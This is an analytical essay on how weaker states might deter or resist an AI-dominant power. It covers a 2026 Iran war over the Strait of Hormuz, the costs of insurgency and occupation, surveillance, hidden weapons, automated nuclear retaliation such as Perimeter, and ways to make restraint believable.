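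Iran's threat to close the strait was more useful once the war had started. Schelling's point that carrying out a threat achieves nothing applies to destroying a city, since nobody can restore it in exchange for a concession. But a closed strait causes new harm every day, so Iran could keep it closed and bargain by offering to reopen it. Reopening the strait became a central American demand in a war that had begun with other aims.

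Iran could cause political damage in the United States without killing many Americans. Republicans lost control of both houses of Congress in November, and voters told pollsters that the economy and the war were among the main reasons. High fuel prices also pushed Trump into an agreement with Vladimir Putin to allow sales of Russian diesel. Froman criticised the agreement in October for funding Russia's war effort and dividing the United States from Europe.

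### Whether Iran won

Shuker and Milburn make the strongest claim for Iran, writing in July that it was "dictating the terms of the peace" because it had survived, kept striking ships and started imposing tolls after signing the memorandum. They also point out that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Iran had attacked with thousands of missiles and drones, sent delegations to Khamenei's funeral.

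The article appeared the day the United States resumed its blockade, which Iran has been unable to break. Admiral Cooper said in October that the blockade had prevented $25 billion of Iranian oil exports. By early December, Iran had obtained neither the reparations nor the end to the blockade that it wanted. Its claim to control the strait had little formal recognition, and the US Navy was escorting ships along the Omani side in defiance of it.

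Froman's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*, published in October, called the record "decidedly mixed". The United States had achieved many of the goals its officials announced at the start. It had destroyed most of Iran's navy and badly damaged its missile forces and economy. But Iran had discovered that relatively few missiles, drones and mines gave it power over the world economy. Froman also noted that American bases, which Gulf states had once welcomed for protection, had become targets.

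Froman's judgement fits the evidence better. Iran's retaliation made the war much more expensive to continue, and it helped the government keep power and avoid an American invasion, although Washington had never clearly committed to one. It didn't save Iran's supreme leader, its navy or more than a thousand civilians. Retaliation did more to limit the attack than to prevent it. The middle position would predict a worse result for Iran once the war had begun, and a better one before it.

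### How far the case applies

The United States in 2026 was far from fully dominant. It had better AI than Iran, but it had not used that AI to build hundreds of thousands of cheap interceptors or automate its weapons factories. It mainly ran short of things that a dominant power might eventually have in abundance. If Pimpale's $100,000 interceptor existed and could do the same job, replacing the 1,500 Patriots would cost $150 million instead of $6 billion.

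Iran also had no nuclear weapons. It could raise fuel prices in American cities but couldn't destroy a city, so the war is little evidence of whether a single surviving warhead would have deterred the attack. It also doesn't show how well a nuclear first strike would work, since the attackers used conventional bombs, spared many coastal missiles and had weeks to search. Against a state with nuclear missiles, an attacker would concentrate its strikes more, use larger weapons and worry less about using up ammunition.

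Geography helped Iran more than any technology did. Few weaker states lie beside a passage that carries a fifth of the world's seaborne oil. Froman names the straits of Malacca, Gibraltar and Dover as other places where a country might try something similar, but none borders a likely rival of the United States, and North Korea has no equivalent passage.

American aims were limited as well, though they changed during the war and at times included replacing the government. The United States did not invade. When it bombed Kharg Island, which handles about 90% of Iran's oil exports, it avoided the oil facilities. A dominant power determined to conquer the country could have occupied the coast and islands along the strait, although Iran could still have fired missiles from farther inland.

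AI might also make the threat that kept the strait closed less effective. A 1% risk cost only 30 cents a barrel in the earlier example, and much of the difficulty was that crews might die. A dominant power with uncrewed tankers could accept the losses as an ordinary expense, keep sending ships and spread Iran's weapons over more targets. If 200 tankers sailed each day and Iran fired ten weapons at them, with 95% intercepted, each ship would have a 0.25% chance of being hit. Iran would have to fire 40 weapons a day to raise the risk back to 1%, and even that might no longer keep the ships away.

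## Insurgency and the cost of occupation

The United States bombed Iran for months but never tried to govern it. A dominant power that invaded a weaker state and stayed would also have to control the population, which might take more than the country was worth. In the earlier inequality, s is close to 1 for this threat, because a first strike on military targets leaves most of the population alive and able to resist. The chance that some of them will resist, w, is also high. D is the weak term, because an insurgency does its damage slowly and mostly inside the occupied country, and the occupier can limit its losses by withdrawing.

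### Why strong states have lost small wars

France held Indochina for more than 60 years with a locally based army of about 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 men there, and it still lost. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) attributes such defeats to what each side had at stake. The insurgents had everything at stake, but they could not invade France or the United States, so for the stronger state the war was limited. As casualties and taxes rose and the government drafted more young men, people at home asked why they should make these sacrifices to fight an enemy that did not threaten them.

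On this account, insurgents win by lasting until the stronger state can no longer sustain the war politically. Only about 3% of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu, the battle that ended French rule. The United States never had more than about 0.25% of its population in Vietnam. Both countries could have sent many more soldiers, but their governments could no longer get political support for sending them.

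Mack recognised exceptions. The Soviet Union, which believed its own security was at stake, quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Settlers fight much harder than a distant government because they would lose their homes and position. Dictatorships can suppress protest at home, but army officers tired of Portugal's African wars still overthrew its dictatorship in April 1974.

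The main objection to Mack is that a state's power doesn't show how much it cares about winning. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, points out that Britain fought two small South African republics because it thought the sea route to India depended on the outcome, and that American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility. The objection matters here because a dominant power that invaded out of fear of hidden nuclear weapons would not consider the war minor, and its voters might tolerate heavy losses.

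Arreguín-Toft proposed that strategy decides these wars. He measured each side's power by multiplying its armed forces by its population, halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments, and studied wars in which that side was still at least five times as powerful. He called a strategy direct if it targeted the enemy's forces and indirect if it targeted the enemy's will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is an indirect defence. He called indirect attack barbarism, meaning systematic violence against civilians, including some bombing campaigns.

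Among the 173 wars that could be classified, the stronger side won 76% when both sides used the same approach, while the weaker side won 63% when they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted an average of 4.9 years, compared with 2.7 for the others, which gave domestic opposition in the stronger side's country more time to grow.

The weaker side has won more often over time. The win rates below come from Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, *How the Weak Win Wars: A Theory of Asymmetric Conflict*, as reported in a review by Schu (2013). The last column comes from the 2001 article, which covered slightly fewer wars.

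| Period | Wars | Weaker side won | Wars with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 12% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 21% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 35% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51% | 22% |

Arreguín-Toft thinks the trend arose because weaker sides learned from Mao Zedong's success in China to avoid fighting on the stronger side's terms. Schu's best criticism is that weaker sides also did better when both sides used the same kind of strategy. They won 7% of those wars in the early nineteenth century and 32% after 1950, so something other than strategy must have changed.

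Strategy seems to explain only a small part of the trend. The two sides used opposite strategies in only 22 of the 173 wars. The weaker side won 14 of those and about 35 of the other 151. The share of wars with opposite strategies rose by 16 percentage points between the first period and the last. Since the weaker side's chance of winning was about 40 points higher in such wars, this increase would raise its overall win rate by about seven points, but the rate actually rose by 39. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which makes the weaker side's record look better than it was.

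Nationalism and the Cold War probably account for some of the rest. A dominant power might face weaker insurgencies than the United States did in Vietnam, because it would have no equal rival to arm the insurgents. But Arreguín-Toft found that even without outside support, weaker sides were three times as likely to win when the two sides used different strategies, so foreign help can't be the whole explanation either.

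### Iraq and Afghanistan

American-led forces removed the Taliban government in about two months in 2001 and took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. The United States then stayed in Afghanistan for 20 years, and the Taliban returned to power as it left. American troops spent almost nine years in Iraq, withdrew in 2011 and went back in 2014 to fight the Islamic State. About 4,500 American service members died in Iraq and 2,400 in Afghanistan.

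Brown University's Costs of War project publishes the best-known estimates of the wider financial and human toll. Its *Findings* put the price of all the American wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $8 trillion, including care for veterans over the coming decades. At least 940,000 people died directly from the violence, and the total is at least 4.5–4.7 million when deaths from disease and the collapse of services are included. These figures also cover Pakistan, Syria and other countries, so the totals for Iraq and Afghanistan alone are lower.

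American service members made up less than 1% of the direct deaths. A population that resists therefore suffers far more than the occupier, and its leaders can't promise in advance that people will accept this. The prospect of insurgency did not deter either invasion. Savell (2026) writes in *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11* that wars always cost far more than political leaders say at the outset. If leaders believe their own low estimates, the threat of a long insurgency has little effect on them until after they invade. The memory of a previous costly occupation may deter them more than that threat does.

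### One million people to control 50 million

Military planners often use a rule of thumb that stabilising a hostile or disordered country takes about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. A country of 50 million would need

50,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000,000

The rule depends on population rather than on the number of insurgents because most of the force guards towns, roads and checkpoints. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, based the higher end of his range on two British campaigns. In Malaya in 1952, about 111,000 soldiers and full-time police controlled 5.5 million people. In Northern Ireland, about 32,000 controlled 1.6 million. Quinlivan said the cases illustrated his argument rather than proved it, and warned that a large enough force does not guarantee success. He concluded that some countries have too many people for any outside force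 to stabilise.

Later research supports a link between troop numbers and success but not a precise threshold. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density* says the standard figure rests on "some questionable assumptions". *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010) examined 41 campaigns against insurgents and estimated a 50% chance of success with 16 personnel per 1,000 people and a 75% chance with 40. For a population of 50 million, those ratios require 800,000 and two million personnel. The study counted a campaign as successful if the insurgents had not won militarily, so even two million might produce only a stalemate. Its ratios also include only the people living where the fighting took place, so the totals would be lower if much of the country stayed peaceful.

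Some of the million could be local police. In Malaya, police made up about 64% of the force, and most of them were local. With the same mix, the occupier would need 640,000 police and 360,000 soldiers. American officials estimated during the war in Afghanistan that each soldier there cost about $1 million a year, so the soldiers alone would cost $360 billion a year, or about 45% of American defence spending. The soldiers would also have to be rotated home. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of an army is deployed at once on six-month tours, each soldier gets only a year at home between tours. Keeping 360,000 soldiers in the country on that schedule would take an army of almost 1.1 million.

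### Machines in place of soldiers

Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people willing to help them. In the nineteenth century, fighters in the Caucasus ambushed Russian columns and disappeared into the beech forests of Chechnya. Arreguín-Toft describes how the Russians eventually felled so many trees that they could bring up heavy artillery, and resistance collapsed in 1859. AI surveillance could similarly remove hiding places in cities by tracking people with cameras, drones and phone records.

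Autonomous machines could also do much of the guarding and patrolling. If they let each person do the work of ten, the force of one million would shrink to 100,000, or two per 1,000 inhabitants, slightly below the peacetime United States ratio of about 2.3 police officers per 1,000. The occupier would need no draft and would lose few soldiers, which would remove two of the main pressures in Mack's account. Mack also describes American troops mutinying, deserting and murdering officers late in the Vietnam War, and machines would not lose morale in this way. Voters might still object to the expense or to what the machines did, but such objections alone have rarely ended an occupation.

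Studies of China suggest that digital surveillance can suppress unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local police purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of unrest. Police bought more of the technology after unrest. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but it had less effect where police had already bought more of the technology. The weather comparison helps separate the technology's effect from the tendency of police in troubled places to buy more of it.

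Surveillance may not make control cheaper, though. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) compares Chinese counties, which adopted digital surveillance systems at different times. After adoption, counties arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods, but they also spent more on security. Xinjiang, the region with China's most intensive surveillance, advertised roughly 100,000 police and other security jobs in the year to mid-2017, according to research by Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, or about four for every 1,000 inhabitants, in addition to the existing police. Better AI could do many of those jobs now, but the governments in these cases already had police, courts and local officials who spoke the language, and a foreign occupier would start with much less.

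### Informants and mistakes

Occupying forces have usually learned who the insurgents are from local people. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile phone coverage improved between 2004 and 2009. Phones made it safer for residents to report insurgents and easier for the authorities to listen in, though they could also have helped insurgents to organise. The study can't fully separate the effects of tips and interception. AI would greatly increase the benefit if most of it came from interception, but if it came from tips, the occupier would still need local people who wanted it to win.

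Replacing soldiers with machines could mean fewer tips from local people. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and argued that states began losing more often because their armies became mechanised. Soldiers in vehicles had less contact with local people, so they were worse at identifying insurgents and at rewarding or punishing the right people. Mehrl (2023) notes in *Rage and the Machines* that the effect of mechanisation is still disputed. An army of robots would have even less human contact, although its sensors would collect far more information than a tank crew could.

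Punishing innocent people creates new insurgents. Suppose 50,000 of the 50 million inhabitants are insurgents, and an AI system identifies 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The occupier arrests 49,500 insurgents and about 500,000 innocent people. If one relative or friend joins the insurgency for every ten wrongful arrests, the insurgency gains about 50,000 members and is about as large as before. If the system wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people, the insurgency gains about 5,000 members and shrinks by about 90%. A large improvement in AI could therefore turn a failing campaign into a successful one, provided that the occupier wanted to avoid arresting innocent people.

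Local allies are also hard to automate if the occupier wants to leave a stable government behind. The Afghan security forces had about 300,000 members on paper in 2021 and collapsed within months as American troops withdrew. The Taliban won partly because many soldiers and officials saw no reason to die for the government. Surveillance could have exposed those negotiating with the Taliban, but it couldn't have made the others willing to fight.

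### Refusing to work

People who can't fight may still go on strike, work slowly or damage equipment. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. But the advantage was slight in campaigns against foreign occupation or for self-determination, the kinds relevant here. A government that depends on its own citizens has more to lose from their refusal to cooperate than a foreign army does.

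Surveillance may provoke open protest rather than drive people to secret sabotage. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2022), Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski used secret police records from communist Poland and found that places with more secret police officers had less sabotage but more protests. To check that the police weren't just going where protests were likely, they used the Church's assignment of priests who were secretly informers. They concluded that surveillance angered people and encouraged them to show openly where they stood. Poland's secret police relied on human spies, however, whereas AI might find the organisers of a protest before it began.

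Strikes hurt an occupier that needs workers. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's Ruhr region to take coal that Germany owed as reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and the German government paid them to stay away. Deliveries fell sharply, but the payments helped destroy the German currency, and the government ended the campaign that September. The troops left in 1925 after an international agreement on reparations. With automated mines and trains, France could have taken the coal without the miners, and the strike would have hurt only Germany.

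A dominant power that did not need the population's labour would also have less reason to win its loyalty. Arreguín-Toft found that barbarism could defeat guerrillas militarily but was a poor way to gain lasting political control. France used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but the scandal strengthened opposition to the war in both France and Algeria, and France gave up Algeria within five years. Brutality can also fail militarily, as it did for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan in the 1980s. But an occupier that wanted only land or minerals, and cared little about losses or outside opinion, could drive people out of the areas it wanted and guard them with machines.

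### Control without occupation

A dominant power might want obedience or disarmament, and it can sometimes get either without governing the country. It could destroy any weapons factory it found, threaten individual leaders and leave the local government to collect taxes and repair roads. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and at first left most of his government in place. Savell estimates that this operation and the American strikes on boats in the region cost over $4.7 billion in a year. The wars after 2001 cost $8 trillion, about 1,700 times as much.

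A dominant power's ability to compel obedience from a distance is also limited. In *At What Price Victory?*, Sullivan (2008) compared major powers' military interventions by their aims. When force alone could achieve the aim, interventions lasted 15 months on average and 75% succeeded, but when success depended on the target's cooperation, they lasted 36 months and fewer than half succeeded. Force alone can destroy a known factory, but making a government hand over weapons that nobody can find requires its cooperation.

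Iraq shows why a power that first tries to control a weaker state from a distance might still invade. After 1991, the United States and its allies contained Iraq for 12 years with sanctions, air patrols and occasional bombing. But American leaders could not confirm from outside that Iraq had disarmed, and in 2003 they invaded. A hidden nuclear weapon would create the same problem, because the surest way to look for it is to control the territory and question the people who might know. Control at a distance would feel unsafe, which would push the dominant power toward an occupation that an insurgency would make expensive.

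The value of that combination depends on how much AI reduces the cost of occupation. In the earlier example, overthrowing the weaker state's government was worth 100 units to the dominant power. If governing the country afterwards cost 15 units a year for ten years, the total of 150 would exceed the gain from conquest. If machines cut the annual cost to five units, the total would be 50 and the invasion would be worthwhile. Resistance would still deter a power that needed skilled workers, wanted to be seen as legitimate or had voters who objected to ruling by force. It would do little to deter one that wanted only to disarm its rival and leave.

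## Making a hidden threat believed, and the dangers of doing so

A hidden weapon can't deter an opponent that doesn't know about it, but evidence that it exists may help the dominant power find it. Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* illustrates the first problem. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but it has not yet announced the machine when a rogue American general orders an attack. Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the fictional machine didn't need secrecy to work. Many real capabilities do, because an opponent that learns of them can counter them. In the 1960s, the United States hid how well it could track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the US Navy needed years to recover part of that ability.

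A weaker state therefore needs to prove that it has a weapon without giving its opponent the information needed to destroy it. Missile submarines are better suited to this than most weapons. A government can show a submarine to photographers and test its missiles in public, because only the submarine's position at sea has to stay secret. A biological weapon is harder to advertise, since an opponent that knows the disease can prepare for it. Hacked access to a power grid is harder still, because the defender can remove the hackers once it has proof. A state that has planted a bomb abroad can hardly prove anything about it without helping its opponent narrow the search.

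### What each kind of signal reveals

A vague hint reveals almost nothing, but a state with no weapon could drop the same hint, so the opponent has little reason to believe it. Bluffing can also backfire. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney mentions a story that Soviet aircraft flew over a military parade, circled out of sight and flew over again to make the fleet look larger. In the mid-1950s, American fears of a "bomber gap" helped justify building many more American bombers. A dominant power that half-believed a hint might similarly build more sensors.

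A demonstration is more convincing, but it may prove the wrong thing. A nuclear test, for example, shows that a state can build a bomb, but not that it has hidden one where a first strike would miss it. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis. It might do so when it wants to avoid using force, make brinkmanship less risky, or compensate for weakness on the battlefield. A state facing a dominant power could be in all three situations at once.

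The state could also give up one hidden weapon to prove that it has others. In the earlier example of 20 hidden weapons, a dominant power with a 95% chance of finding each one had a 64% chance of missing at least one. If its leaders saw only a 10% chance that the arsenal existed, they would put the chance of a surviving weapon at about 6%. Seeing one weapon might convince them that the other 19 existed, but studying it might also raise their chance of finding each of those to 99%. They would then put the chance that any survived at about 17%, almost three times as high as before. If they had already thought the arsenal 50% likely, the same disclosure would lower their estimate from 32% to 17%. The disclosure might also fail to convince them, because a state with only one weapon could show it and lie about having more.

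Deception sometimes lets a state show what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States allegedly did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by letting Soviet intelligence learn that the technology was real while feeding it misleading technical details. In 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. A weaker state would find such deception harder, because it would have to mislead an opponent with much better intelligence than its own.

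Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they can replace it and the opponent may struggle to counter it. In 1983, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and Soviet air defence forces were slow to change. A weaker state would have few substitutes for its hidden weapon, and its opponent could respond quickly. By these criteria it should keep the weapon secret, although few states would have a greater need to be believed.

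### Deliberate ambiguity

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though outsiders have long believed it does. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at its Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside. Israel's policy therefore does little to hide the arsenal's existence. It mainly avoids an open admission, which might bring sanctions or encourage neighbours to build their own weapons. A weaker state whose opponent didn't know whether it was armed would be much less secure.

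*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models that position as a game. A small power decides whether to try to acquire advanced weapons and whether to admit inspectors, and then a big power decides whether to attack. Some big powers would attack in any case and some never would. Others are opportunists, which attack a small power they know to be unarmed but usually leave an armed one alone.

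If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed small power is in danger, so it has a strong reason to arm. If it can refuse inspection, the big power's doubt may protect it even if it has no weapons. Ambiguity can therefore reduce the spread of weapons and even benefit the big power. But an opportunist may also mistakenly attack a small power that turns out to be armed.

A small power that has weapons may prefer not to reveal them. In the model, a few small powers are reckless enough to share their weapons with terrorists, and the big power might take an announcement as a sign of such recklessness. Baliga and Sjöström also mention Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. He refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies, but the doubt did not prevent the 2003 invasion.

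Better AI surveillance would work like the inspectors in this model, except that the small power couldn't refuse it. By exposing states that were only pretending to have weapons, it would give them a reason to acquire real ones. Ambiguity would protect unarmed states only while the dominant power believed that enough states in their position were armed. In the earlier example of an attack to overthrow a government, the dominant power would need to see at least a 4% chance of a usable weapon to be deterred.

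### Why a defeated government might not retaliate

A government with one weapon left after a disarming strike could destroy a city, but this wouldn't restore its arsenal or drive off the attacker. The dominant power could still destroy every city the government had left. It could also offer to spare the leaders, or to grant amnesty to the officers guarding the weapon, in return for its surrender. Schelling's point that carrying out a failed threat achieves nothing is especially strong here, because the weaker state might also lose everything that had survived if it retaliated.

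An attacker could strengthen these reasons by using the smaller, more accurate warheads that Pimpale describes, which would kill fewer people and so leave the victim with more to protect. In the earlier example, the dominant power put the chance of a weapon surviving at 10% and the chance of the government using it at 50%. If an attack with these warheads cut the chance of use to 15%, the dominant power's expected loss would fall from 250 units to 75, less than the 100 units it expected to gain.

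But leaders don't always make this calculation. They may want revenge, or feel bound by what they promised. Those who expect the attacker to execute them have little to lose, so an attacker trying to overthrow a government can't easily offer its leaders a reason to hold back.

Pimpale suggests that rivals could reduce their uncertainty about each other's resolve by playing war games together, or could negotiate on the assumption that each would act as aggressively as possible. He also considers using AI to imitate individual leaders. A good imitation could hurt a state that was bluffing, because the dominant power might use it to discover the bluff. Pimpale admits that the dominant power might still regard extremely self-destructive threats, such as exploding salted bombs at home, as bluffs.

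### Orders given in advance

A government can make retaliation more believable by deciding on it before an attack. With pre-delegation, it tells subordinates when they may retaliate without asking. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. Iraq's missile commanders had similar orders in 1991. Pre-delegation allows retaliation even if leaders or communications are lost, but a commander can still lose the will to fire, accept an amnesty or fire by mistake.

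The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers who spoke after the Cold War. By their accounts, it entered service in 1985 and worked in steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they found such signs, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the military command.
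4. If it couldn't, authority passed to a few duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. Those officers could launch special rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet engineers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership reportedly rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. Outsiders know little about its present form.

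Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, who wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions. If the accounts of the duty officers are right, it is only a partial precedent. Moscow also kept the system secret, so it did little to deter the United States. One of its purposes was apparently to reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. Leaders who knew this had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so the system may have made a mistaken launch less likely.

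A weaker state facing an AI-dominant power would have stronger reasons to automate. It might have very few weapons, only minutes to decide, and leaders whom its opponent could locate and kill. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but Rendall and his co-authors doubt that every nuclear state would keep such a promise.

Copying Perimeter might not be enough, because a dominant power might kill the leaders and disable their weapons without a nuclear explosion, and a system that requires one would not respond. The weaker state could drop that condition and have the system retaliate whenever it lost contact with the capital, but this would make accidents much more likely. If each of the two conditions has a 1% chance of a false reading in any year and the errors are independent, the chance of both being wrong in the same year is 0.01%, or about 0.1%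 over ten years. With only one condition, the ten-year risk is almost 10%. In the earlier example of automatic launch, a risk above 8% made attacking safer for the dominant power than holding back.

Human judgement has prevented at least one such error from spreading. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. AI might interpret sensor data better than the 1983 equipment did, but Rendall and his co-authors warn that opponents can manipulate AI systems. A dominant power might feed the system false signals that the capital was safe, while someone else might provoke a launch by making the capital appear destroyed.

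An automatic threat also works only if the opponent believes that nobody will switch it off. Sensible leaders would want an off switch in case of a false alarm, but it would weaken the threat because the dominant power could capture those leaders and force them to use it.

### Acting before the threat is lost

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asks why states fight when both would save lives and money by agreeing on the likely result in advance. Delaney applies the argument to advanced AI, using the example of two imaginary countries. If Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, they should be able to split whatever they are fighting over roughly 80 to 20.

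Suppose the prize is worth 100 units and each side loses 10 by fighting. Strongland expects 70 from a war and Weakville expects 10, so both prefer any deal that gives Strongland between 70 and 90. Now suppose Weakville has a hidden weapon that raises its chance of winning from 20% to 50%, and it can't reveal the weapon without losing it. Weakville now expects 40 from fighting, while Strongland, unaware of the weapon, still expects 70. No deal can satisfy both, because their expectations add up to 110 and the prize is worth only 100. Keeping the weapon secret can therefore help cause the war that the weapon was meant to deter.

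AI could make such misjudgements more common. Rendall and his co-authors note that outsiders can't count AI capabilities the way they can count aircraft or missiles. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems.

Fearon's second explanation is a commitment problem, meaning that a state can't make a believable promise about what it will do later. If Strongland expects to be certain of winning next year, it may promise not to take advantage, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. Weakville can get 10 by fighting now and might get nothing later. Delaney thinks a lead in superintelligence would make this problem especially severe, because other countries might no longer be able to punish the leading country for breaking its word. He gave a country that developed superintelligence alone a more than 50% chance of gaining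 a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had investigated the same question replied that the chance was below 10%, mainly because it is hard to remove an opponent's second strike.

In his essay on deterring superintelligence, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence alone. If it did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its response would delay American AI by at least six months. Together these imply about a 42% chance of a serious attempt to stop the American project, more probably through hacking and sabotage than missiles. Rendall and his co-authors see reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. But they also note that the United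 States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Fear of a shared disaster may not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows in a model of the AI race that making the disaster larger needn't slow competitors if all of them would suffer it no matter who went first.

The phrase "use them or lose them", which strategists often apply to a state about to lose its weapons, makes nuclear use sound more attractive than it would be. A weaker state that destroyed a city to avoid losing its last weapon would give the dominant power every reason to destroy it in return, so firing first makes sense only if the weaker state's leaders think an attack is almost certain. They would more likely disperse the weapons, loosen control over them, sabotage data centres or make demands while they still had something to threaten with. Each of these steps could frighten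 the dominant power into attacking. Rendall and his co-authors add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

### Theft, leaks and mistaken blame

Loosening control also makes theft easier, because more people can reach a weapon and fewer have to approve its use. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with Moscow about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A dominant power could make a similar offer to a weaker state, since a stolen weapon would endanger both states. But the weaker state might suspect that a lock designed by a far more advanced opponent contained a hidden way to disable the weapon. It would find it easier to accept published general principles, which it could use to build its own locks.

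Pimpale warns that a state hurrying to build a biological deterrent might accidentally release a disease from its own laboratory. If nobody claimed responsibility for an outbreak or explosion, it would be unclear whom to punish.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender that several opponents might attack and that can only estimate who was responsible. If one opponent becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less, which makes attacking safer for them. A weaker state that advertises a hidden weapon could have the same effect. If three states were equally suspect, the dominant power would give each a one-in-three chance of being responsible for an unexplained attack. If one of them then announced a hidden weapon and came to seem four times as likely to be responsible as each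 of the others, the dominant power would put that state's chance at 67%. Another state could then attack and let the first take the blame.

### Hunting the deterrent or leaving it alone

A dominant power that wants to attack has a reason to search for hidden weapons, but one that only wants to be safe has to weigh the risk of leaving them alone against the risk that a search provokes their use. Suppose a rival's hidden weapon has a 1% chance of destroying a city through accident or theft over ten years, and a search would eliminate 90% of that risk. Searching makes the dominant power safer only if the chance of provoking the rival into using the weapon is below 0.9%. Watching quietly might meet that condition, but raiding a suspected site probably wouldn't.

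Leaving the weapon alone may also make a preventive war less likely. In a model by Patell and Guest, a rival holds back from such a war only if

p × V ≤ c

Here p is the chance that the leading state will later use its superiority to destroy the rival's independence, V is what the rival would lose if that happened, and c is what it would lose by going to war now. If V is 1,000 units and c is 300, the rival will tolerate a p of up to 30%. If it keeps a hidden weapon that would deter half of such attempts, it can tolerate an underlying risk of up to 60%. If the leading state hunts for the weapon, it removes this reassurance while the rival may still be able to start a war.

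There is some precedent for accepting this kind of vulnerability. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. But Washington had little choice about Soviet missiles, and a government that could remove a threat to its cities would find it much harder to justify leaving it in place to voters. It could probably tolerate a few submarines in a rival's home waters, but almost certainly not a bomb in one of its own ports.

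### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI made it easy to do so. They call this strategy restraint, and it faces two problems. A penalty for breaking its promise that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the country much richer and more powerful. Leaders and their aims may also change, so a sincere promise from one president is little evidence of what the next will do.

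These problems rule out some familiar ways of showing good faith. Spending money on a peaceful gesture proves little, because a state secretly planning to attack would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, and so would also pay for the gesture. Patell and Guest also suggest requiring Congress to review first strikes, but old legal definitions might not cover an automated strike. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers in combat and end in an hour.

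Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would give something valuable to a third party in advance and forfeit it if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest favour computer chips, which could sit in another country while American companies used them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them.

They identify three difficulties. If the United States gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. It might also take the deposit back by force, though it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time. The most serious problem is deciding how much to deposit. In the earlier example, overthrowing a government was worth 100 units, so the deposit would have to be at least that large. If AI doubled the value of conquest every year, the deposit would have to reach 800 units after three years, and few governments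 would hand over so much.

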